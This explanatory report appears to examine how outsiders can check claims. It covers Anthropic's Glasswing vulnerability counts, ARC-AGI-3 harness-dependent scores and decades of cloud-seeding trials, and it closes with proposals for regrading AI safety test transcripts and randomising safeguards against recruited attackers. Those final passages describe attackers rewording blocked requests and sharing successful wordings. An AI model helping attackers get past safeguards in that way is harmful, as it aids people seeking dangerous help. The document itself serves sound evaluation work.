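Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck has checked the figures several times. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of findings. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported that another 4,866 had been sent to maintainers but not marked as fixed. The ledger also held 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. Since early September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000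 candidate flaws to its total and 15 fixes to its ledger.

Both counts of fixes, 629 and 217, come from Anthropic. KIberblick found that they differ because they were counted differently. The 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied, while VulnCheck used the 217 marked "fixed" in the ledger. VulnCheck's own research suggests that 217 is too low. Garrity found 442 public vulnerability records crediting Anthropic, although a record doesn't always mean that a fix exists.

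The choice of denominator matters even more. Dividing 217 by all the candidates gives 0.6 percent (Poireault's article gives "less than 0.5%", which is slightly wrong). Most of those candidates had never reached a maintainer, so nobody could have been expected to fix them. Dividing Anthropic's 629 by the 5,087 reported flaws gives 12 percent, which is still low but is a fairer measure of what happens after a report. Many of the reports were probably recent, however. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counted only 2,096 reported flaws awaiting a fix, less than half the November number.

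VulnCheck also questioned how the share of valid findings could have risen to 94.2 percent while duplicates and withdrawals accumulated. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the rate covers only findings the firms reviewed, and that a real flaw counts as valid even if someone had already reported it or the maintainer doesn't intend to fix it. The 94.2 percent figure can therefore be correct but of little use to a maintainer deciding whether a report is worth reading. It also doesn't apply to the 83 percent of candidates the firms didn't review, because Anthropic gave priority to flaws that looked serious instead of selecting a random sample. On the dashboard, Anthropic calls the number of valid findings only "one proxy for impact" and the number of patches a more reliable one.

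Maintainers themselves have judged the reports less favourably. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had published 34 of Anthropic's reports by early November. They rejected 19 as not vulnerabilities, rated six as low in severity and had yet to assess nine. This is one project, and Anthropic sends some reports to maintainers without outside review, so the result doesn't refute the 94.2 percent figure. KIberblick also cites an analysis in which Claude rated about nine in ten flaws as critical or high in severity, while maintainers gave about half of them those ratings. There is therefore good evidence that Anthropic's models find real flaws, but much weaker evidence that most of those flaws are serious.

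VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which gives it reason to be harsh, and KIberblick notes that VulnCheck's review ends with an advertisement for its products. KIberblick also has a stake, because it runs a small AI-based flaw finder. These interests matter less because anyone can check VulnCheck's count against the ledger.

Anthropic had not answered Poireault's request for comment when the article appeared. It had given part of its explanation a month earlier in *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), which cites a shortage of people to validate findings. A week after VulnCheck's review, Anthropic announced in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that, from January 2027, maintainers would normally have 30 days before it published a serious flaw and 45 days before it published any other, down from 90. The company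 also promised to publish overdue reports of serious flaws after a further 30 days. These changes will give outsiders more reports to check. Anthropic said its reason was the growing risk that someone else's AI will find the same flaw, and did not mention VulnCheck.

It will also be possible to check that Anthropic hasn't rewritten its findings. The ledger shows a hash, a string of characters computed from the details of a finding, for each flaw the company has reported or plans to report. If anyone changes the details, the hash no longer matches, so the company can't quietly improve a finding later. Naming a primary endpoint in advance similarly prevents a researcher from choosing the best result. A hash can't show whether the flaw is real, or what the company left off the list. The security writer Bruce Schneier had complained in June about how much Anthropic was asking people to take on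 trust (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*), and the hashes address only part of that complaint.

### One model, two scores

People sometimes dispute what a developer's number means even after an outside test confirms it. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive puzzles that come without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. It measures ability, not safety, but the dispute over its scores would arise with a safeguard test too. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, runs models itself and keeps some of the puzzles semi-private.

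ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two setups. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The adapted one uses the developer's own software to preserve the model's internal reasoning between moves and condense long conversations. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the standard setup, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9 percent on the adapted one, at a cost of about $19,000. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that it still scored 96.7 percent on the adapted setup with reasoning turned off.

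The next version produced a similar gap. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on the adapted setup and 70.3 percent on the standard one. The choice of setup also changes which company is ahead. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard setup with 81.2 percent, but ARC Prize's main results table lists it at 97.72 percent and OpenAI's model at 100 percent.

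OpenAI had argued about an earlier model that a test always measures a model together with the software around it. ARC Prize replied that a common setup makes comparisons between companies fair, as The Decoder reported. Both arguments are reasonable, because the adapted score is more useful to a customer who will use OpenAI's software and the standard score to someone comparing models under the same conditions.

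Many people compared scores from the two setups, though they shouldn't have. The comparison that spread in September set GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 percent against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, but only Sol's score came from the standard setup. Astra scored 62.7 percent on that setup, so the improvement was real but much smaller than it looked. TNW admitted that its launch coverage had made the same comparison without a warning.

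The higher score usually matters more to a safety evaluator. If the test setup limits what the model can do, a test of whether it could help someone do serious harm may miss an ability that attackers can use. The evaluator therefore needs the developer's best software as well as the model.

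## Reanalysis of the original data by outsiders

Hill could test the 15 percent increase in rain claimed for Utah because records of the rain and of the seeded months still existed. Anyone who reanalyses a rain experiment needs a list of the days on which the experimenters seeded and the readings from each gauge on each day. With these, a critic can repeat the original calculation and then change one choice at a time, such as using different control gauges or putting back days the original analysts left out. Gauges well outside the target are especially useful. If rain also increased where no silver iodide could have gone, something else probably caused the increase.

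### Israel's two successes

For many years the best evidence for cloud seeding came from Israel. In 1982 the journal *Science* ran an article titled "Cloud seeding: one success in 35 years". In the first Israeli experiment, Israel 1, aircraft released silver iodide over either the north or the centre of the country, chosen at random each day. *The Israel 4 Cloud Seeding Experiment* (Benjamini, Givati and colleagues) reports 15 percent more rain over 364 experimental days between 1961 and 1967, with a p-value of 0.009. Israel 2 ran from 1969 to 1975 and gave a 13 percent increase in the north, with a p-value of 0.028. Routine seeding of northern Israel began in 1975 and lasted until 2013.

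Israel 1 had a crossover design, in which each area serves as the other's control. The analyst takes the average rain in the north on days when the north was seeded and divides it by the north's average on days when the centre was seeded. The centre gets a ratio of its own in the same way, and the estimate is

effect = √(north's ratio × centre's ratio)

Suppose the days drawn for the north happen to be 20 percent wetter everywhere. The north's ratio is then too high by a factor of 1.2 and the centre's is too low by the same factor, so the errors cancel when the two ratios are combined. They don't cancel if the increase is larger in one area than in the other.

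The 13 percent for Israel 2 came from a different calculation, the double ratio. This compares the target with a control area, here a coastal strip upwind of the aircraft:

double ratio = (target rain on seeded days / target rain on unseeded days) ÷ (control rain on seeded days / control rain on unseeded days)

The northern target received 1.41 times as much rain on seeded days as on unseeded ones. The coast, which the silver iodide could not reach, received 1.25 times as much, so most of the difference was natural. Dividing 1.41 by 1.25 gives 1.13, or a gain of 13 percent. This estimate is right only if naturally wetter days increase rainfall by the same proportion on the coast and in the hills.

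### Opposite results in the north and south

Israel 2 also had a southern target, in the centre of the country, but the early analyses covered only the north. *The second Israeli rainfall stimulation experiment* (Gabriel and Rosenfeld, 1990) reported results for both areas, fifteen years after the experiment ended. The apparent gain in the north came with an equally strong apparent loss in the south. Analysed together as a crossover, the two areas gave a ratio of about 1.00, or no effect. Gabriel and Rosenfeld could not tell whether seeding had really increased rain in the north and reduced it in the south, or whether chance had produced one or both results.

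The most damaging number in the dispute came from two insiders. Gabriel had analysed Israel 1, and Rosenfeld went on to defend the Israeli programme for two decades. Anyone with the data could have calculated the number in 1975.

Rosenfeld soon offered a physical reason for the difference. Desert dust can help ice form, so silver iodide may do little in dusty clouds, and the south gets more dust. Rosenfeld and Farbstein (1992), in *Possible influence of desert dust on seedability of clouds in Israel*, divided the northern days by whether observers had reported dust haze. They found a 26 percent increase on the 202 days without dust and no effect on the 182 days with it. The idea is plausible, but they divided the days after seeing the results, so it is still a hypothesis for another experiment to test.

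In *A New Look at the Israeli Cloud Seeding Experiments* (1995), Arthur Rangno and Peter Hobbs of the University of Washington reported that in Israel 1 the supposed effect of seeding also appeared outside the target areas, in the buffer zone between them and in parts of Lebanon, Syria and Jordan. It even appeared on the coast, only a few kilometres downwind of the aircraft. They concluded that Israel 1 had a "lucky draw", meaning that chance had assigned naturally wetter days to seeding.

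They objected to Israel 2's choice of control gauges. On days when the north was seeded, rain was heavier across most of Israel, Lebanon and Jordan, and the increase in the northern target was not unusual. The increase was unusually low along a small stretch of coast, and the experimenters had picked their control stations there after the experiment began. Almost no other choice of controls made the northern increase statistically significant.

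Rangno and Hobbs also disputed the physics. The case for seeding Israel's clouds was that they held plenty of supercooled water and few ice crystals. But newer measurements by Zev Levin's group at Tel Aviv University often showed more than 100 ice crystals per litre at temperatures as high as −10°C, over ten times the earlier figure, and adding ice to a cloud that already has that much does little good. Bruintjes (1999), in *A Review of Cloud Seeding Experiments to Enhance Precipitation*, cautioned that these measurements covered few clouds. Benjamini and colleagues describe later research flights that did find a lot of supercooled water over the hills, but also natural processes that do some of what seeding is meant to do.

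Four sets of comments on the 1995 paper appeared in the same journal in 1997, and Rangno and Hobbs answered each. Although seeding continued in northern Israel, Bruintjes thought the exchange had clarified many of the issues but weakened the Israeli experiments' reputation as the best example of successful seeding.

### Storms that reached further inland

Levin, Halfon and Alpert (2010) reanalyzed the daily records in *Reassessment of rain enhancement experiments and operations in Israel including synoptic considerations*, using dates from the company that did the seeding and rain measurements mostly from the Israel Meteorological Service. They reproduced the original result for the north almost exactly, so the original arithmetic was correct. They then applied the same method elsewhere.

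| Comparison | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Israel 2, north, as first published | 1.13 |
| Israel 2, north, recalculated | 1.12 to 1.13 |
| Israel 2, north and south as a crossover | about 1.00 |
| Central Israel, inland against coast, on the days seeded in the north | 1.15 |
| North, all usable days from 1949 to 2007 | 1.00 |

The fourth row suggests that the hills received extra rain on those days with or without silver iodide upwind. Levin and his co-authors traced this to the weather. Deep low-pressure systems affected 41 percent of the seeded days in Israel 2 but 28 percent of the unseeded days, and winds were about a fifth stronger on the seeded days. Strong winds push rain clouds inland, so the hills gain more rain than the coast. The coast was therefore a poor control on the days randomly assigned to seeding.

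This is good evidence, but weaker than it looks, because aircraft were seeding off the central coast when the north went unseeded. The centre was therefore not an unseeded control. The ratio of 1.15 may be largely the inverse of the southern loss in the crossover. Gabriel and Rosenfeld's ratio for the south was 0.85, and 1 divided by 1.15 is 0.87. Either favourable weather inland or harmful seeding in the centre could produce these figures. Harmful seeding is less likely given Israel 3, a randomised experiment that ran in the south from 1975 to 1995 and found no effect.

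The ratio of 1.00 in the last row has a different weakness because it comes from a comparison without randomisation. After 1975 the operator chose which days to seed and mostly skipped those with light rain. Critics usually object to this kind of comparison when it favours seeding.

### What survived the replies

In *Comment on "Reassessment of rain experiments and operations in Israel"*, the defenders Ben-Zvi, Rosenfeld and Givati (2011) argued that the historical comparison was invalid because rainfall in the hills had been declining relative to the coast. Rosenfeld and Givati had blamed air pollution for the decline and thought seeding had partly offset it. The defenders also said the weather explained less than half of the northern gain, and that their critics had ignored Israel 1, whose crossover design protected it from this bias.

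Levin, Halfon and Alpert (2011), in *Reply to comment by Ben-Zvi, A., D. Rosenfeld and A. Givati*, answered that the ratio of hill to coastal rain had fallen within three years of the end of Israel 2, too suddenly for pollution to be the cause. They also challenged the defenders' attribution of 5 points of the 13 percent gain in the north to weather and the other 8 to seeding. By the same reasoning, seeding would have caused about 9 points of the 15 percent loss in the south, but Israel 3 had found no such harm.

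Another of their arguments weakens both sides' claims. Even twenty weather variables together explained only about 43 percent of the variation in the ratio of hill to coastal rain, so nobody could divide the effect between weather and seeding to the nearest few percent. That undermines the defenders' claim of "less than half" and equally prevents Levin and colleagues from showing that weather accounted for the whole gain.

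Israel 1 is harder to judge. Its crossover design protects against days that are wetter everywhere, but not against days that favour one area. The people who had held the daily averages told an earlier review team, which reported in 2006, that the data were on old computer tapes and would be difficult or impossible to recover. *Glaciogenic and Hygroscopic Seeding*, an appendix to the National Research Council's 2003 report, notes that the likelihood of a lucky draw turned out to equal the significance level, which means the p-value of 0.009 had already allowed for luck.

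That is correct for a single experiment, but people singled out Israel 1 because it had succeeded where most others failed. If fifty teams independently tested a worthless treatment, the chance that at least one got a p-value of 0.009 or lower would be 36 percent. The extra rain in Jordan and Lebanon also needs explaining. A lucky draw is probably the best explanation for Israel 1, though nobody can now prove it.

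The crossover result for Israel 2 held up best under reanalysis. The defenders accepted it and pointed out only that Gabriel and Rosenfeld had published it first. Israel 2 was meant to confirm Israel 1, but it failed to do so when analysed as designed. That failure had been in print for 23 years when Israel suspended routine seeding to run a new randomised trial, Israel 4. After Israel 4's disappointing result, Israel ended routine seeding.

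### Climax and the Colorado River Basin project

The strongest American evidence came from Climax, Colorado, where scientists at Colorado State University ran two randomised experiments on winter clouds in the 1960s. Rangno and Hobbs reanalysed these too, in *A reevaluation of the climax cloud seeding experiments using NOAA published data* (1987), using records published by the US government's weather agency.

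In their second paper, *Further Analyses of the Climax Cloud-Seeding Experiments*, Rangno and Hobbs (1993) pointed out that the experimenters had chosen their control stations halfway through Climax I. Only the second half was therefore a fair test, and seeding had no effect in that half. They also found mistakes in the experimenters' randomisation. They then calculated where the wind would have carried the silver iodide. In south-westerly winds, the category with the largest reported gain, it was unlikely to have affected snowfall at Climax.

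Some reviewers did not read this as a refutation. Bruintjes wrote that the reanalyses still left a possible increase of about 10 percent, and the National Academies appendix gives the same figure. The two passages are worded almost identically, so they hardly count as independent opinions, and neither explains how there could be a 10 percent gain when the reanalysis found no effect after the controls were fixed.

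By then the government had spent heavily on the strength of the Climax results. From 1970 to 1975 the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that supplies much of the West's water, paid for the Colorado River Basin Pilot Project in the San Juan Mountains. It was a randomised test over more than 1,200 square miles, with up to 87 recording gauges. Climax scientists helped to design it. Lewis Grant and Paul Mielke, who had published the first Climax results, co-wrote *A pilot project of weather modification for the San Juan Mountains* (1974), the final report on the design. The project failed to confirm the Climax gains. Its evaluators saw favourable signs when they divided the days into blocks of three and six hours, but they made those divisions after the fact.

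Rangno was a forecaster on the project for all five seasons and published an account of it in 2025 on the blog *Climate Etc.* According to Rangno, the trouble began in November 1975, when a project meteorologist told the *Durango Herald* that he would reanalyse all the university's experiments. The experimenters then rechecked their own work. By 1977 they had acknowledged that storms on the seeded days were naturally heavier, and in 1979 they withdrew the results of both Climax experiments at a conference in Banff.

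The only evidence for the retraction is the account of Rangno, who has spent much of his career attacking these experiments. But if the retraction was made aloud at a conference, as he says, that would explain why it seems to have left little trace in print. The Climax group published again in 1981, and in 1999 Bruintjes still described Climax as the most compelling American evidence and said it had been challenged only "recently". Rangno also admits that insiders who knew of problems kept quiet, as he did for most of the project.

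These reanalyses depended on rain records kept by people other than the experimenters, and on surviving lists of seeded days. They also depended on a few stubborn people, such as Rangno, who worked on his reanalysis for about 25 years. No agency had the job of checking the results, and the critics had no power to stop the seeding when they found something wrong.

### Regrading an AI developer's tests

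The transcript of an AI test is the equivalent of the rain record. It contains the request, everything the model wrote or did in response, and the grader's verdict. An outsider who has the transcripts and the grader's instructions can regrade the responses without access to the model. System cards usually give rates and a few excerpts, which are not enough for regrading.

Regrading has already changed published results for coding ability, where the records are often public. SWE-bench tests models on real faults in open-source software. A model's fix passes if the software then passes a set of tests. Teams that want a place on the public leaderboard submit their fixes, so others can check them. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write additional tests, ran the submitted fixes again, and found 345 that SWE-bench had wrongly marked as passing. The corrections affected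 24.4 percent of the entries on one version of the leaderboard and 40.9 percent on another, and changed 29 rankings in all. They came less than two years after the benchmark's release, compared with fifteen years for the southern half of Israel 2.

Reanalyzing safety tests would take more reading by hand, but the method is simple. Suppose a developer runs 5,000 attacks and its grader marks 100 answers as harmful, so it reports a failure rate of 2 percent. A reviewer reads those 100 and agrees that 80 are harmful. The reviewer also reads 400 of the other 4,900, chosen at random, and finds 4 harmful answers that the grader missed, or 1 percent, which suggests that it missed about 49 of the 4,900. The corrected rate is 129 in 5,000, or 2.6 percent, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 2 to 4 percent. If the developer had released only the 100 answers marked as harmful, the reviewer could not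 have found any missed answers and could only have lowered the rate, to 1.6 percent.

Regrading can't correct for a weak set of attacks, just as recalculating the double ratio couldn't remove the bias in Israel 2's choice of coast. It also can't show whether the developer dropped some requests, or ran the test several times and released only the best run's transcripts.

Developers have several reasons for withholding transcripts besides the risk of helping attackers. Transcripts may contain dangerous answers about biology. Published questions can end up in the training data of later models, which spoils the test. Requests taken from real use may identify the people who wrote them. Competitors can also learn from a model's detailed reasoning, and OpenAI gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the full reasoning of its o1 model in 2024. None of these reasons justifies withholding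 the grader's instructions, or the harmless requests that the developer's filter blocked, once personal details are removed from those requests. A developer that publishes nothing also avoids embarrassment.

Delay matters more for AI products than it did for cloud seeding. Anthropic went from Claude Fable 5 to version 5.2 in about five months, so even a one-year reanalysis would have covered a product that customers had already replaced. It could still show whether the developer's grading was reliable, which matters if the same grader marks the next model. Once a developer withdraws a model, outsiders can't rerun the test, so the transcripts become the only evidence. A developer that can't publish them could leave a complete copy with another organisation at launch and publish a hash of the file, as Anthropic does for its software flaws. The second copy would guard against what happened to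 the tapes from Israel 1.

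## Randomised trials that separated the operator from the evaluator

The people who reanalysed the Israeli and Colorado experiments disputed choices that others had made years earlier, such as which gauges to use as controls. Trial designers can settle such choices before there are any results, and can assign the seeding and the measuring to different organisations. A few cloud-seeding trials have done both, with varying strictness.

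### Missouri and Florida

Project Whitetop in Missouri was an early attempt to separate the two roles. Braham (1979), in *Field Experimentation in Weather Modification*, recalled that critics were accusing commercial seeders of manipulating their data, and that his group at the University of Chicago wanted a design that would avoid such complaints. In the summers of 1960 to 1964, the group used morning forecasts to pick 198 suitable days, of which 102 were randomly assigned to seeding. Wayne Decker of the University of Missouri, who processed the rain gauge readings, learned which days were seeded only after he had tabulated the averages.

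So the people in the field knew which days were seeded, and only the analyst was blind. It rained less on the seeded days, in the target area and outside it. The statistician Jerzy Neyman, in a comment on *Field Experimentation in Weather Modification*, suspected a problem with the randomisation. On some kinds of day the shortage of rain extended up to 180 miles away and could begin in the early morning, hours before seeding was due to start, so silver iodide can't have caused it.

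The field staff held the envelopes with each day's decision, and the meteorologist in charge sometimes admitted a day that fell just short of the rules. Someone who knows the next assignment can steer stormy days towards one group, perhaps without meaning to. Braham replied that the random decision always came after every other decision about the day, and thought chance could explain the shortage. There is no proof that anybody looked in an envelope early, but blinding the analyst did not address doubts about the choice of days.

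The Florida Area Cumulus Experiment, or FACE, is a better example of how to treat a promising result. In its first phase, FACE-1 (1970 to 1976), aircraft dropped silver iodide flares into the tops of summer clouds to make them grow and merge. *Scientific Weather Modification Experimentation in the United States* reports apparent increases in rain of about 25 percent over the whole target area and about 50 percent in the most heavily treated part. The meteorologist Joanne Simpson pointed out in a comment on Braham's article that six or seven very wet seeded days accounted for most of the difference.

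The experimenters called FACE-1 exploratory, and on 1 June 1978 they published a design for a confirmatory trial, *The FACE confirmatory program (FACE-2)*. They wanted a total of 35 to 60 days, seeded or unseeded, on which the aircraft dropped at least 60 flares. On the unseeded days the flares would contain only sand. Nobody would reveal which days were seeded until the team had processed all the rainfall data. In 1981, with the assignments still secret, the team published *FACE-2 data reductions and analyses (prior to disclosure of the treatment decisions)*.

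They also declared three levels of success. The first and weakest required rain on seeded days to be heavier and peak later than on unseeded days. The second required more rain in the six hours after seeding on days with at least 60 flares, and the third required the same on all days. Each level had to be met before the next could be attempted. After three summers and 61 days, FACE-2 had failed at the first level.

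This doesn't prove that the seeding was useless. If a handful of storms can produce a 50 percent gain in one trial, 61 days is a small sample for the next. The team also didn't try to observe the steps between the flares and the rain, so it couldn't tell which step had gone wrong. But without the declared levels, the experimenters could probably have found some group of days on which seeding looked good, and published that.

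### Two mountain ranges in Wyoming

Wyoming separated the roles more completely. The state paid Weather Modification Inc., a North Dakota company, to do the seeding and, under a separate contract, paid the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) in Colorado to evaluate it. The Wyoming Water Development Commission's *Wyoming Weather Modification Program* describes the project as unique among state-sponsored programmes for the size of its evaluation. The project ran from 2005 to 2014 and cost $14 million, according to *Wyoming Weather Modification Pilot Program* (Busto and Kowalski, 2015), a memo to Colorado's water board with the project's draft executive summary attached.

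The randomised trial covered six winters and two ranges in the south of the state, the Medicine Bow and the Sierra Madre. When both had cold enough air, supercooled water and a suitable wind, one range was chosen at random for four hours of seeding from burners on the ground. The other served as its control, as in the crossover design of Israel 1. Most storms hit both ranges, which cancelled out much of the difference between storms. According to the draft summary, this can cut the number of cases needed by half or more. Because each range took both roles, a difference in their usual snowfall could not bias the result. Each site had three gauges, and the staff who checked the readings did not know which range the company had seeded.

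Breed, Pocernich and colleagues (2011), in *Evaluation of the Wyoming Winter Orographic Cloud Seeding Program*, had expected 60 to 70 cases a winter, but the weather provided an average of 26. The state legislature twice extended the funding to collect more. Of the 154 cases collected, the evaluators dropped 23 because of poor gauge data and 13 because too few burners were working, which left 118.

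Breed, Rasmussen and colleagues had estimated in *Evaluating winter orographic cloud seeding* (2014) that detecting a 15 percent gain would take 110 cases and a 10 percent gain 236. With the number of cases it had, the trial could be expected to detect a gain at the top of the range people usually quote for winter seeding, but not one in the middle.

The main analysis, which the evaluators had specified in advance, showed 3 percent more snow with a p-value of 0.28. The draft summary wrongly describes this as a 28 percent probability that the result occurred by chance, a common misreading of p-values. The p-value and the planned sample sizes imply a 95 percent interval of very roughly −7 to +14 percent. By the same planning formula, detecting a true gain of 3 percent would take about 2,450 cases, or more than 90 winters at Wyoming's rate.

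### How 3 percent became 5 to 15

The evaluators then looked for reasons why the main result was so small, and found two. Silver iodide from the Sierra Madre sometimes drifted downwind to the Medicine Bow range when that range was supposed to be the unseeded control. Outside reviewers of the design had warned about this. And in some cases few burners had run, so little silver iodide was released into the clouds. Removing the affected cases raised the estimate:

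| Analysis | Estimated gain in snow |
|---|---|
| Main analysis, 118 cases | 3% |
| Without 21 cases in which instruments on the ground detected drift | 4% |
| Without 18 cases in which a computer model showed drift adding snow | 9% |
| Only the 62 cases with at least 27 of a possible 32 burner-hours | up to 17% |
| Computer simulation of three winters, with and without seeding | 10 to 15% |

The draft summary estimates a gain of 5 to 15 percent based on this "accumulation of evidence". It gives no formula for combining the results, and the only estimate the evaluators had committed to in advance is outside that range.

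Both explanations are physically reasonable. Drift would make the control range snowier and hide part of the effect, and an underdosed cloud should respond less. A trial in Australia's Snowy Mountains had shown a similar pattern, with an increase of 4 percent in the main analysis and about 14 percent in well-seeded cases, but the Australian analysts had also chosen that subgroup afterwards. The number of burners in use depended partly on the wind direction, so the 62 cases may differ from the rest in weather as well as dose. The draft summary concedes that the evaluators had split the data several times "to achieve a positive result" and could not call these figures statistically significant.

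The simulation isn't independent confirmation either. It compares two runs of a model, so it shows what seeding does only if real clouds behave like the model's. The model got the timing of supercooled water wrong in about a third of the cases.

FACE-2 suggests that the next step should be to declare the 27-hour threshold in advance and run the trial again. Wyoming had collected about ten such cases a winter, and even a test for a 15 percent effect would have taken about 11 more years.

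Press coverage also dropped the conditions attached to the range. NCAR's figure applied only to suitable storms that received enough silver iodide. By the project's estimate, such storms bring about 30 percent of the winter's snow. Terry Deshler, a retired University of Wyoming professor who advised the project, calculated a gain of 1.5 to 5 percent for the whole snowpack. SweetwaterNOW's *UW Scientists Contribute to Cloud Seeding Research* quoted him, but its opening sentence gave the effect on snow accumulation as 5 to 15 percent. It also quoted Bart Geerts, another Wyoming professor, who stressed the 3 percent figure and its p-value.

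Geerts had seen how a small sample can mislead. A study using a research aircraft had suggested gains of up to 25 percent in seven storms, but two more years of flights did not find an effect that large.

The choice of figure matters to a buyer. In the draft summary, a 10 percent gain from suitable storms over 60 percent of the seedable area would yield 7,100 acre-feet a year at about $53 per acre-foot. With a 3 percent gain, each acre-foot would cost nearly $180. The state was selling a limited amount of water from one reservoir at $30 per acre-foot, and the federal government was selling some from another at $75.

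A later journal evaluation by Roy Rasmussen of NCAR and his colleagues did not confirm the headline claim. Benjamini and colleagues summarise its 2018 result as a small positive effect, with evidence far too weak to rule out no effect.

### How separate the evaluator was

Weather Modification Inc. was more involved in the research than the separate contracts suggest. The company wrote the 2005 feasibility study that found considerable potential for seeding in Wyoming, and its employee Bruce Boe co-authored both design papers. SweetwaterNOW reported in December 2014 that NCAR had tested the data independently of the operator. *Evaluation of the Wyoming Weather Modification Pilot Project (WWMPP)* (Rasmussen, Weeks and colleagues, 2015), presented at a conference in January 2015, listed Boe as a co-author. He was also the first author of the seeding trade's 2004 reply to the National Research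 Council.

Boe could hardly have changed the 3 percent figure, because the method was already published and the staff checking the gauges were blinded. He was also the first author of a paper on the ground measurements of drift, but removing the cases those measurements identified added only one percentage point. The interpretation of the result was far more open to influence because it had no fixed rules, though there is no evidence that he swayed it. Readers who had heard that the evaluator was independent should still have been told that the operator's employee was a co-author.

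An evaluator that is separate from the operator can still have an interest in whether the work continues, as NCAR did in Wyoming. The draft summary recommends that the state consider a working programme and evaluate it with snow gauges and computer modelling. That advice may well have been right, but NCAR had developed the seeding model, and the summary allots $200,000 of the $222,700 evaluation budget each season to modelling.

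### Israel 4 and its sealed envelopes

Israel 4 began in 2013, after 38 years of routine seeding, and was designed to evaluate the programme as the country ran it. The Israel Water Authority funded the trial and appointed a steering committee. A branch of the national water company did the seeding, the meteorological service measured the rain, and statisticians on the committee controlled the randomisation.

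A day qualified only if it met written conditions, including the wind direction, the cloud temperature, at least 2 millimetres of forecast rain and a working aircraft. Once a day qualified, the seeding staff opened the next sealed envelope to learn whether to seed. The statisticians had arranged the single-day envelopes in blocks of 14, seven to seed and seven not to, to keep the groups balanced. They didn't tell the staff about the blocks, because anyone who knew could have predicted the last envelope in each block. Whitetop's critics had found that trial lacked this protection.

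The trial also had a better baseline than Israel 2, which had compared rainfall in the hills with rainfall on the coast, a comparison that failed because of winds that carry rain inland. Israel 4 used a weather model's forecast of how much rain would fall on the hills without seeding, which can account for the day's winds. The forecast's correlation with rain in the target area was 0.85 on unseeded days, compared with 0.65 for coastal rainfall over the experiment. The forecast left about 28 percent of the variation unexplained, while coastal rainfall would have left about 58 percent.

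Benjamini and colleagues report that the target averaged 15.77 millimetres of rain in seeded periods and 13.27 in unseeded ones, a difference of 19 percent. But the forecasts averaged 11.90 and 10.21, so the seeded periods were expected to be about 17 percent wetter anyway. Dividing one ratio by the other leaves a gain of 1.8 percent (the rounded averages give slightly more). The forecasts were too low overall, but this affected both groups equally and cancelled out.

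The team could be criticised for switching to a different forecast model from the one in the original plan. It switched because the new model tracked rain better on unseeded days, a fair reason that doesn't depend on the apparent effect of seeding. The team also put its data and code online, so a sceptic can check the analysis.

Israel 4's analysts classified every period by the assignment in its envelope, whatever happened afterwards, a rule that medical researchers call intention to treat. One period counted as seeded even though no plane took off. The Wyoming trial had dropped cases with too few working burners. That gives a cleaner test of whether silver iodide works, but Israel 4's rule gives a better idea of what a customer gets from an operator whose equipment sometimes fails. Israel 4's planes also took time to fly up and down the seeding line, and reached only a small fraction of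 the clouds they might have treated.

The protocol allowed researchers to test other questions, such as whether seeding worked better in certain clouds, only after the main result was in, and it required a statistical correction for testing several of them. No subgroup result was presented as the main finding. Rosenfeld and Givati, who had defended Israeli seeding against Levin's group, co-wrote the paper, as did an employee of the Water Authority. Because the rules were fixed beforehand, their involvement gives little reason to doubt a disappointing result and, if anything, makes it more credible.

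### What a null result leaves open

The 95 percent interval for Israel 4 runs from −11 to +16 percent, which includes both zero and the 13 percent gain that Israel 2 reported for the north. If the true gain were 13 percent, a result as low as the observed 1.8 percent would occur about 7 percent of the time. A trial with this much scatter had only a slightly better than even chance of detecting a 13 percent gain.

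The planners had aimed at a larger effect. Their simulations showed that about 300 experimental periods, mostly single days, would give 80 percent power to detect a 20 percent increase. The number needed grows with the inverse square of the effect, so halving the effect quadruples it:

n ≈ 300 × (20 / effect in percent)²

At the 35 to 40 periods a year that the committee expected, this gives:

| True increase in rain | Periods needed | Years |
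|---|---|---|
| 20% | 300 | 8 to 9 |
| 13% | about 710 | 18 to 20 |
| 10% | 1,200 | 30 to 34 |
| 5% | 4,800 | 120 to 137 |

Israel 4 collected only 206 periods in seven years, but its results varied less than planned, probably partly because of the forecasts, and its power to detect a 20 percent effect was about what the planners wanted. Even with that lower variation, detecting a 5 percent effect would take some 2,600 periods, or about 90 years at 29 periods a year.

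A seller can therefore avoid refutation by lowering its claim. A trial of seven or eight years can provide strong evidence against a claim of 20 percent, but if the company then claims 5 percent, no trial that a sponsor would pay for can refute it. A sponsor can ask for evidence of a gain large enough to cover its costs, and treat the product as a failure without that evidence, even if it has a small effect.

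The committee could also have ended the trial early for success after four years, but only if the p-value was below 0.001, because repeated looks at the data raise the risk of a false positive. The ratio at that point was slightly below 1. After seven years, the committee recommended stopping. The final gain would have had to exceed 11.3 percent to be significant, and even if seeding really increased rain by 25 percent, one more winter had only about a 0.3 percent chance of raising the measured gain that far. Benjamini and colleagues add that their result does not mean seeding can't work in Israel or elsewhere under other conditions.

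### Switching a safeguard on and off at random

An evaluator hardly needs randomisation to test a filter that judges one request at a time, because they can run the same request with the filter on and off. Randomisation becomes useful when the outcome depends on what a person does next. A blocked attacker may reword the request, open another account or give up, and an evaluator can't observe the same person's first attempt both with and without the safeguard. The evaluator could instead recruit a few hundred skilled attackers, randomly assign each to a version with the safeguard on or off, and count how many in each group obtain dangerous help within a day.

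Israel 4's envelope method would work here almost unchanged. The evaluator would keep the list of assignments and release each one to the developer's system only after an attacker had qualified for the trial. Contamination between groups is a risk, as it was in Wyoming. An attacker who finds a successful wording with the safeguard off may pass it to one facing the safeguard switched on, so the evaluator would have to keep the groups apart.

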